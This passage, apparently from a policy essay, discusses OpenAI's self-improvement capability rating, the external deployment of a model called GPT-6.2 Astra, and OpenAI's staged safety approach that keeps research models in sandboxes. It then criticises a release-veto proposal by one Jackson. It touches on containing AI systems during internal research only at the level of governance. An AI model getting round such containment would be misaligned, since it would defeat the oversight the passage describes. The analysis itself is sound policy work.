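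The self-improvement rating raises the same issue. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is rated High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That effect comes mainly from OpenAI's own use of the model, so refusing to sell the model would not reduce the effect much. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached that level earlier.

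The day after that launch, OpenAI published an account of its safety measures that treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. During research, OpenAI plans to keep models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Treating the stages separately matches the risk better than making a single decision before launch. Jackson's proposal looks incomplete by comparison, because a government that could only veto releases would have had no authority over the evaluation in July.
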